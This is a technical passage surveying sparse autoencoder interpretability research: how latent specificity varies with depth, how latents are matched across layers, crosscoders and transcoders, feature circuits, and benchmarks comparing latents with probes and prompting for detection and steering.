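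Using the same activation cut-off at every layer makes the test stricter where activations are small. Selecting a fixed percentage of latents at each layer, such as the top 1% by score, avoids this problem, but the share that passes is then the same at every layer and can't show how specificity varies. A score that doesn't depend on activation scale, such as precision at a fixed sensitivity, can have the same cut-off at every layer.

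Training text also affects which latents a dictionary contains. Minegishi and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the sentences from their test collection had higher precision, while those trained on general web text had higher recall. A profile that takes its early layers from one group and its late layers from the other could therefore show a change in specificity that comes from the training text. Training all the autoencoders on the same text avoids this, but the text may still suit some layers better than others. Dictionaries trained mainly on English could miss Thai script in early layers but still have good latents in the middle layers for concepts that the model represents the same way in both languages.

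Information can also move between token positions. In Gemma 2 2B, information about a word's spelling has moved away from the word's own token by about layer 17. A profile measured only at that token would show first-letter latents becoming less useful around that layer, even though the model still has the information.

### Checking a profile

Researchers should match the width, site, training text and L0 of the autoencoders as closely as possible. They should also plot L0, the fraction of variance unexplained and the number of live latents under the specificity profile. If specificity dips exactly where reconstruction is worst, the dip may well come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

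Repeating the profile at other settings is a stronger test. Gemma Scope 2 has two widths and two L0 targets at every layer, which allows four profiles of the same concept. A peak at the same depth in all four is unlikely to depend on one particular width or L0. The four could still share a fault from the training text or the design.

Seeds are harder to vary because public suites include few or no repeat runs with different seeds. Suppose three training runs give 12, 15 and 9 specific latents at layer 10, and 14, 10 and 13 at layer 11. The averages, 12.0 and 12.3, differ by far less than the runs within each layer do, so there is no evidence of a difference between the layers. With only one run per layer, the counts could have been 9 and 14, which would look like a sharp rise. If training several autoencoders for every layer takes too much compute, repeating the training only for the layers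 on either side of an apparent change would still test the most important part of the profile.

A linear probe at each layer gives a reference that doesn't depend on the dictionary, because it uses the full activation. The following made-up F1 scores show how it can change the interpretation:

| Layer | Linear probe | Best latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | The concept is hard to read from the activation |
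| 10 | 0.92 | 0.45 | The activation contains the concept, but no single latent matches it |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.88 | One latent detects the concept almost as well as the probe |

The probe shows that the information is already present at layer 10, so the later rise in specificity reflects how the dictionaries divide up the activation. Without the probe, the latents would wrongly suggest that the model acquires the concept between layers 10 and 20. Absorption or splitting might have spread the concept over several latents at layer 10. A probe restricted to a handful of latents could reveal this.

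Neither score shows that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers have to intervene at each layer, for example by removing the latent's contribution and measuring the effect on a relevant output. They should also patch in the whole activation as a control. In Gemma 3 4B, latents that distinguished Norwegian from Swedish had no effect at layer 24, but patching the whole activation had hardly any effect either, so the result was more informative about the choice of token position than about the latents. At layers 15 to 17, patching the whole activation did switch the output to English, so the latents' failure there was much more informative.

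### Why a specific latent doesn't locate a computation

Even a reliable profile doesn't show which layer computes a concept. The residual stream carries information forward, so if layer 5 adds a direction for a concept and no later layer removes it, the direction is still present at layers 6, 7 and 20, and the dictionaries there can all have a specific latent for it. The first good latent may also appear only at layer 8 because the dictionaries at layers 5 to 7 used their latents for other things.

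Some specific latents represent information that no layer computed. For example, a latent at layer 1 that fires only on "freezer" may just detect the word's input embedding. Heap and colleagues found latents with accurate labels even in transformers with random, untrained weights.

Autoencoders trained on attention or MLP outputs give better evidence, because they describe what one step of a layer adds to the residual stream. The profile by Andrylie and colleagues uses MLP outputs, so it shows which layers add language-specific information. But an MLP can also strengthen a signal from earlier layers, so a layer that adds this information may not have been the first to compute it.

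To test whether a layer is necessary, a researcher can replace its attention or MLP output with an average and check whether a probe at a later layer still detects the concept. If the probe fails, the layer contributes something necessary, though earlier layers may have done most of the computation. If the probe still succeeds, another layer may have supplied the same information.

Activation patching has a similar limitation. Qian and Scherrer point out that their results show where information becomes available at the last token, which isn't necessarily where the model computes it. The jump in reading-comprehension accuracy at layer 17, for example, could occur because the model computes the answer at that layer, or because attention brings in an answer that earlier layers computed at another position.

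## Following a feature from one layer to the next

A depth profile shows how specific the best latent at each layer is to a concept, but not whether the latents at two layers represent the same feature. Matching index numbers don't indicate that they do, even in Gemma Scope, where every autoencoder started from the same random seed. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) paired Gemma Scope latents by index number and found that the weights in each pair differed widely.

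Researchers can match latents after training, or train one model on several layers so that the correspondence is built in.

### Matching by direction or by activation

The method that needs the least compute compares decoder directions. It matches each latent at layer 12 to the layer 13 latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This requires only the autoencoders' weights, but it relies on the residual stream to carry directions forward from one layer to the next. The method gives a wrong match if the model uses the same direction for different features at the two layers, and it misses a match if the model represents the same feature with a new direction.

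The alternative is to run text through the model and see which latents fire together. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers. They compared every latent with every latent at the next layer, about 6.6 billion pairs, on 10 million tokens. Their measures included the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and two conditional probabilities:

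$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{earlier fires} \mid \text{later fires}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(\text{later fires} \mid \text{earlier fires})$$

These can reveal relations between more than two latents. For example, one layer 2 latent fires on mentions of Estonia. When it fired, two layer 1 latents were active at least 99.9% of the time, one for places in the Baltic region and one for a mixture of names that includes Estonia. The layer 2 latent resembles an AND of these two. Matching it to either one as the "same feature" would be wrong, because it responds to something narrower.

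Matching by activation needs a lot of text. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together 10 times or fewer in the 10 million tokens, and a correlation based on so few cases may be spurious. Two latents can also fire on the same tokens for unrelated reasons. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier latents, the effect on later ones was only weakly related to the correlation between their activations.

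### When the two measures disagree

Suppose each dictionary has three latents, and a text mentions Kenya and later refers to it as "it":

| Latent | Fires on | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 12A | Country names | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 12B | Words that refer back to a country | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 12C | Digits | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 13A | Words that refer back to a country | (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) |
| 13B | Country names | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
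| 13C | Digits | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

In this made-up model, attention in layer 13 copies the country information to "it", and the MLP replaces the old direction at the country's name with a new one. To compare activations, let

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

This is a correlation computed without subtracting the means. It is 0 if two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

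| Pair | Cosine similarity | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 12A and 13A | 0.96 | 0 |
| 12A and 13B | 0 | 1 |
| 12B and 13A | 0.28 | 1 |
| 12B and 13B | 0 | 0 |
| 12C and 13C | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who matches latents by direction would pair 12A, the country-name latent, with 13A and see specificity to country names fall from 100% to zero in one layer. Matching by activation would instead pair 12A with 13B, and specificity would stay at 100%. Latent 13A shows where the country information went. For comparing specificity, the relevant match is 13B, the latent that now marks country names, because specificity depends on when a latent fires.

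Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have a cosine similarity of 1 and a ρ of 0, or the reverse, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations exactly. Their proof concerns two autoencoders at the same site. Between layers, the measures can also diverge because the model itself changes the activations.

### One-to-one assignment

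Picking the closest latent each time can give several latents the same partner. Balagansky and colleagues instead look for the one-to-one pairing of all latents in two dictionaries that minimizes the total squared distance between paired weights. But every latent then gets a partner, even if none fits. In the example, the best pairing by direction joins 12A to 13A and leaves 12B with 13B, even though 12B and 13B are at right angles. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one-to-one.

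They also adjust the weights before matching, because the norm of residual stream activations grows with depth. A JumpReLU latent with threshold θ and decoder direction d contributes at least θd when it fires. In a step they call folding, they multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold, divide the encoder weights and bias by the same number, and set the threshold to 1. This leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, but the decoder weights now include each latent's scale.

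Folding can change which latents match. Suppose a latent at layer 12 has direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 10. One candidate at layer 13 has the same direction and a threshold of 20, and another has direction (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 10. Without folding, the squared distances between decoder weights are 0 and 0.4, so the first candidate is closer. With folding, the distances are 100 and 40, so the second is closer. If the model had only doubled the feature's strength, folding would cause a wrong match.

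Balagansky and colleagues tested folding on Gemma 2 and report a lower matching error. However, they measured this error with folded weights, and the folded method minimizes that same error, so it was bound to score lower. Two other tests give better evidence. With folding, GPT-4o mini more often judged the descriptions of matched latents to have the same meaning, and matched latents more often fired together.

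### Carried over, transformed or new

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, work backwards from a latent in the residual stream after a layer. They find its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the residual stream before the layer, and to any latent in the layer's MLP or attention output. The combination suggests where the feature came from:

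| Similarity to the earlier residual stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and transformed |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph, which traces a latent's possible ancestors back to the start of the model.

Laptev and colleagues checked the categories in Gemma 2 2B by recording which of a latent's matches were active when it fired. The pattern was unstable in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. The share of latents with only a residual-stream match rose from layer 16 onward, and the share with only an MLP match fell after layer 18. Late layers therefore seem to create fewer features than middle ones. However, a latent can also look new because the previous dictionary happened to have no latent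 for its feature.

They also tested whether the matches were causal. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted a matched latent's contribution from the activation and checked whether the later latent stopped firing. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity does help identify causes. Removing a match had less effect when matches at other sites were also active, which suggests the feature had more than one source.

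### How far matches last

Balagansky and colleagues matched latents at layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 with those at later layers and had GPT-4o mini compare their descriptions. Similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Matching distant layers directly worked better than chaining matches between neighbouring layers, as one would expect if errors accumulate. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, only 59% of five-step chains would be right.

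Before layer 10, almost no matched latents had the same meaning. This may be partly because the autoencoders' L0 varied widely in the early layers. It was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, but stayed between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

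In GPT-2 small, the trend with depth was reversed. Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed on if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. More than half of the latents at each layer had no such successor, and this rose to 80% in later layers. Other latents persisted, including a chain of latents for panic that ran from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step.

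A cutoff of 0.95 may count a feature as lost when it has only split. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if several latents divide up the inputs of one latent, the ρ between the original and each part is the square root of that part's share of the original's mean squared activation. After an even split in two, each half has a ρ of about 0.71. Even a part that keeps 90% has a ρ of about 0.949, which just misses the cutoff. (For latents that fire rarely, ρ and the ordinary correlation are nearly the same.)

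Balcells and colleagues found latents that seem to specialise in this way. One at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 fires mainly on evidence in court. A search with a strict cutoff might find no successor to the layer 2 latent, even though the model has only divided the feature into more specific ones. Balcells and colleagues also looked for the missing features in the next layer's reconstruction error, along the features' old directions, and saw no sign of them. They suggest that these features split or merged, though features that moved to a new direction would give the same result.

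Some latents would go unmatched between layers even if the model changed nothing between them, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations with different seeds can share fewer than half of their latents. The baseline for a match rate between layers should therefore be the match rate between two training runs at one layer.

### What cosine similarity misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many causal links cosine similarity would find between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked for triples in which a residual-stream latent from layer 7 and an MLP latent from layer 8 together predicted a residual-stream latent from layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured the change in the predicted latent.

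In 38,125 triples, the effect was strong, meaning at least two standard deviations of the third latent's activation. In 88% of these, neither earlier latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to the third. A high similarity was still informative, since the effect was strong in 70% of triples where the MLP latent's similarity to the third latent was at least 0.7. In Gemma 3 4B, where only the 30,000 top-ranked triples were tested, the 0.7 cutoff missed a smaller share of the strong effects, 54%.

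These figures don't show that cosine matching is wrong 88% of the time, because one latent can help switch on another without representing the same feature, as the Baltic latent might for the Estonia latent. The threshold for a strong effect may also be low. If a latent fires at a strength of 10 on 0.1% of tokens, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of 0.63, or 6% of its usual strength, would count as strong.

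### One dictionary for several layers

Training one model on several layers removes the need to match latents afterwards, but the design then determines what counts as the same feature.

| Model | Input | Target | What links the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | Residual stream, one layer at a time | The same activation | One direction for all layers |
| Group autoencoder | The same, within a group of layers | The same activation | One direction within the group |
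| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers | All of those activations | One latent with a direction for each layer |
| Transcoder | Residual stream before an MLP | That MLP's output | Weights between separate latents |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Residual stream before each MLP | All the MLP outputs | One latent that writes to several layers |
| Sparse-to-sparse | Residual stream entering a layer | The next layer's latent activations | Prediction of one latent from others |

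In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Training took about as much compute as training one autoencoder per layer on the same tokens. With 32 active latents, the fraction of variance unexplained was about 0.1 on the Pythia models, and the delta loss was 0.40 to 0.57. On Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.21 and the delta loss was 1.48, so the reconstructions badly damaged the model's predictions.

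Lawson and colleagues found that individual latents were active at several layers over many tokens, but often at only one layer on any given token. They had expected a latent that became active on a token to stay active in later layers. For a single latent, the variance of the layer at which it was active was about 100 times as large across tokens as within one token. Latents were active at more layers in larger models.

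One possible cause is that the directions used in the residual stream change gradually across layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this by transforming each layer's activations towards the final layer's space, but this made little difference. The TopK activation function may also contribute, because a latent can become inactive at the next layer just because 32 others now score higher.

If unrelated features have the same direction at different layers, a shared autoencoder wrongly matches them by representing both with one latent. Comparing the text that activates the latent at each layer would reveal this error. The autoencoder misses a match when a feature's direction changes between layers and two latents represent the same feature.

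In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) share an autoencoder only between neighbouring layers with similar activations. They measure the average angle between activations at different layers, then repeatedly merge the closest groups. To choose the number of groups, they take the largest distance within each group, average these, and use the fewest groups that keep the average below 0.2. They give the last layer its own autoencoder because that layer's reconstruction errors follow a different pattern.

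If collecting the activations takes A units of compute and training one autoencoder takes T, then training one autoencoder per group takes A + GT for G groups, compared with A + LT for training one per layer on L layers. With A = 2T, putting 22 layers into 10 groups reduces the total from 24T to 12T. In the Pythia models, grouping cut training compute by up to half, with a slight loss of accuracy and similar interpretability scores. In Pythia-410M, the grouped autoencoders left a fraction of 0.138 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.146 for smaller autoencoders trained on every layer with the same total compute.

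Shared dictionaries make specificity easier to compare across layers. Within a group of layers that share a dictionary, a researcher can follow the same latent with the same threshold, so random differences between dictionaries can't create a false trend. But the dictionary may fit some layers better than others, and researchers still need to match latents from one group to the next.

### Crosscoders

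Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder reads activations from several layers together, computes one list of latent activations for each token, and reconstructs every layer from that list:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Here σ is the activation function. A latent has a different decoder direction at each layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes. But it has only one activation per token, so its specificity to a concept is the same at every layer. A crosscoder therefore can't show a feature becoming more specific with depth. The length of the latent's decoder direction can still vary, and it shows how much the latent contributes at each layer.

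In an unrestricted crosscoder, a latent can use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one, which the language model itself could not do. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 are weakly causal, meaning that each latent reads from a single layer and can write only to that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues trained them on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. If one feature at an early layer usually accompanies a different feature at a later layer, a single latent may still represent both, wrongly matching them.

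The computation and memory required rise quickly with the number of layers. If each of four layers has its own latents, and these write to their own layer and all later ones, the crosscoder needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 decoder matrices instead of 4. For 26 layers, it would need 351. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but they still had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

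To save time, they initialized each crosscoder's weights from trained single-layer autoencoders. Joining the dictionaries directly produced duplicates, because a feature that persists across layers has a latent in each. To avoid this, they went through the layers from earliest to latest, and whenever they selected a latent, they excluded its closest counterparts in later layers. They measured closeness by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder weights, which shows how strongly the earlier latent's output would activate the later one. A wrong match would exclude a distinct latent, which the crosscoder would then have to relearn during training.

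During training, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents approximate what a crosscoder needs well. It could also mean that training from this starting point doesn't move the directions far. Comparing the result with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help separate the two explanations.

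### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder takes the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its latents describe what the MLP computes. A feature that passes through the layer unchanged doesn't need a transcoder latent, whereas residual-stream autoencoders would have to represent it again at every layer.

Transcoders let researchers link latents at different layers without treating them as the same feature. If latent i at an earlier layer has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and latent j at a later layer has encoder weights $w_j$, then i directly contributes $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$ to j's pre-activation. The calculation is linear only if the researcher holds the model's attention patterns and normalization fixed, so it leaves out any influence i has on j by changing them.

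Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on that part. McDougall and colleagues also trained skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\, x$$

At the same L0, the skip path lowered the fraction of variance unexplained. In a test on one prompt with the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. However, whatever passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no latent or label, which is a drawback for anyone following features.

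Several MLPs may each add to the same feature, in which case separate transcoders have a latent for it at every one of those layers. A cross-layer transcoder can use one latent instead. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and each later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all latents from layers up to ℓ:

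$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{s \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s \to \ell}\, f^{s}$$

On the same prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to explain the output. Cross-layer transcoders have the same growth in decoder matrices as crosscoders. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

A simpler graph can be less faithful to the model. If the model computes a feature at layer 5 and uses it to compute another at layer 10, a cross-layer transcoder could predict the MLP outputs at both layers with a single layer 5 latent. The graph would then omit the second computation and show the two features as one. Researchers could expose the error by removing the first feature at layer 9 in the language model itself and checking whether the layer 10 MLP output changes.

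### Training latents to predict the next layer's latents

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) gives each layer its own latents but trains them to predict the latents of the next layer. The method starts with a transcoder that takes the residual stream entering layer t and predicts the residual stream entering layer t + 1, with 64 active latents. A second phase reduces the number of active latents to 32 and works backwards from the output. It trains the last layer's transcoder to preserve the model's next-token probabilities, then freezes it and moves to the previous layer.

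At each earlier layer, the training passes the predicted activation through the next layer's encoder, which gives predicted latent activations $\hat{z}^{t+1}$. The loss compares these with the latent activations $z^{t+1}$ that the same encoder computes from the real activation:

$$\mathcal{L}^{t} = \|\hat{z}^{t+1} - z^{t+1}\|_2^2$$

Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In eight language models, latents at neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than they did with comparable methods, including crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. To measure how concentrated the links were, Kaneko and colleagues multiplied one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder and computed the share of each latent's total link strength that came from its five strongest links.

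Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss rewards something close to this result, and they put more weight on tests that intervene on the model. The method also made two passes over the training text, compared with one for the other methods.

The objective may also make features look more persistent than they are, because it rewards a layer 12 latent for predicting layer 13 latents even if the feature itself does not exist until layer 13. For example, a latent that fires on cues for sarcasm could predict a later sarcasm latent well, but it would be wrong to treat the two as one feature. Measuring both latents on the same labelled text would help reveal this error, because the earlier one would also fire on sincere sentences that contain the cues.

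## Testing whether latents matter to the model and beat simpler methods

A language model might not use a latent's direction when it answers a medical question, even if that latent fires almost only on medical text. To find out, researchers change the latent's contribution and see whether the output changes. Even if it does, a simpler method may work better. A classifier trained on the whole activation might detect medical text more accurately, and a one-line instruction might more reliably make the model write about medicine.

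### Removing a latent's contribution

An ablation removes a latent's contribution from the activation and measures how the output changes:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Subtracting a latent's contribution from the original activation leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4), the reconstruction is (3, 3.5), and one latent contributes (3, 0). Subtracting that contribution from the activation gives (0, 4). If the researcher instead subtracted it from the reconstruction and passed the result to the model, the model would receive (0, 3.5), and any change in the output could come partly from the missing 0.5.

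Setting a latent to zero may also produce an activation unlike any that ordinary text produces. Researchers sometimes set the latent to its average value instead (mean ablation). With either method, an effect doesn't prove that the latent's label is right. For instance, removing the latent for "short" also removed information about the word's first letter, because of feature absorption.

### Sparse feature circuits

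Testing latents one at a time is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimate every latent's effect at once and then map the important ones. They trained autoencoders for all three sites in every layer of Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries.

They start with a pair of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric m, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent is the change in m when the model processes the first input but the latent takes its value from the second:

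$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching estimates this by multiplying the slope of m by the change in the latent's activation. If the slope is 0.4 and the activation falls from 3 to 0, the estimate is −1.2. One backward pass gives the slope for every latent.

The estimate can fail when the slope isn't constant. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a latent's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. A fall in activation from 3 to 0 lowers m by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope over several points between the two values. With ten points starting at 0 and spaced 0.3 apart, the slope is 1 at four of them, so the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimated effects mainly in the earliest layers,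 and used integrated gradients in their experiments.

A feature circuit consists of the latents whose estimated effects exceed a threshold and the links between them. It also has to include the reconstruction errors, because the language model can use information in them. These errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and each one is a separate, unlabeled unit in the circuit.

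To test whether a circuit C accounts for the model's behaviour, the researchers mean-ablated everything outside it and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here M is the whole model and ∅ is an empty circuit, with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. On four types of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 units explained most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it.

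This comparison favours the latents, because an error counts as one unit even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. When the researchers removed the residual-stream errors from the circuits, performance collapsed. A fairer comparison is the number of units they had to remove to destroy the model's performance. Removing a few latents was enough, even with all the errors left in place, whereas they had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same result.

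The circuits can also suggest how the model does a task. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match the next verb to "athlete" and ignore "managers". Marks and colleagues found one path that detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. Another path carries this information to the end of the relative clause, using latents that detect the clause's boundary. But the 86-unit circuit they examined had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the model's performance depended on something else. The test sentences also had the same structures as the ones used to find the circuits, so the results may not extend to differently worded sentences. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of latents aren't both consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task.

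### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to correct a biased classifier. They had trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did.

The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents behind the classifier's decisions. They read the text that activated each latent, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They call this method SHIFT. The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

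| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

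The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time. SHIFT beat concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier on how closely the activation resembles a list of concepts. After further training on the original biased data, SHIFT nearly equalled a classifier trained on balanced labels. SHIFT also did far better than removing the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender bias, even though the researchers needed balanced labels to choose those neurons.

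This is good evidence that latents can be more useful than simpler tools, but it comes from one small model and one bias. The researchers also created the gender bias themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the latents. Someone investigating an unknown bias might find it harder to decide which latents to remove.

### Latents as classifiers

Latents have compared less well with simpler methods at detecting concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

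For each task, they took the activation at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents. For the baselines, they applied five methods to the original activation, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding latent-based probes to the available methods would help someone who chooses a method using validation data. This avoids trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test data, which would make latents look better than they are. With plenty of balanced training data, someone choosing this way would pick a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes would slightly lower average test performance.

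The researchers expected latents to help more when the data was poor, because a dictionary of meaningful directions might make the right pattern easier to find. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding latents did not meaningfully improve the average result in either case. They also gave up to half the training examples the wrong label, and ordinary logistic regression again did at least as well as the latents.

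Latents also tended to generalize worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, and it never fired on the French phrase. The latent is highly specific to the English phrase rather than to the concept of a living room.

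An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for latents, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of the tasks, latents beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that could also combine information from several tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the latents more text.

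These results show that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept would usually gain little from an autoencoder. They don't show that the latents fail to match real features, because even the language model's true features might offer little advantage over a probe trained directly on the activation, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge.

### AxBench

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making a model write about a given concept, and tested how well each method detects concepts. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each.

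The benchmark took 500 concepts per layer from the automated labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent with that label. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote training examples that included it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as examples without it. Methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included near misses, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

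For the steering test, each model answered 10 instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the best strength and the other half to measure performance. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single grade of 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that just repeats "bridge" scores 0.

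| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

AUROC is another name for AUC. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detecting and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This simple calculation beat the latents at both detection and steering, and prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents on steering.

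Choosing latents with training examples instead of by the latents' labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the poor detection therefore came from bad labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But even the better-chosen latents barely outperformed a classifier that counts words. Better detection also didn't lead to better steering. The linear probe is a clearer example of this, since it was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods.

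### Latents that detect and latents that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. Researchers usually choose latents by the text that activates them, which favours those that detect input patterns.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that scores output tokens and take the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they strongly increase the latent's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If p is that token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the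 vocabulary, they compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

with and without the intervention, and subtract. Because r is usually tiny compared with V, the output score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Strongly increasing it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Increasing a latent at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

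Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The latent most specific to a concept in the text may therefore come from a layer where latents are poor for steering.

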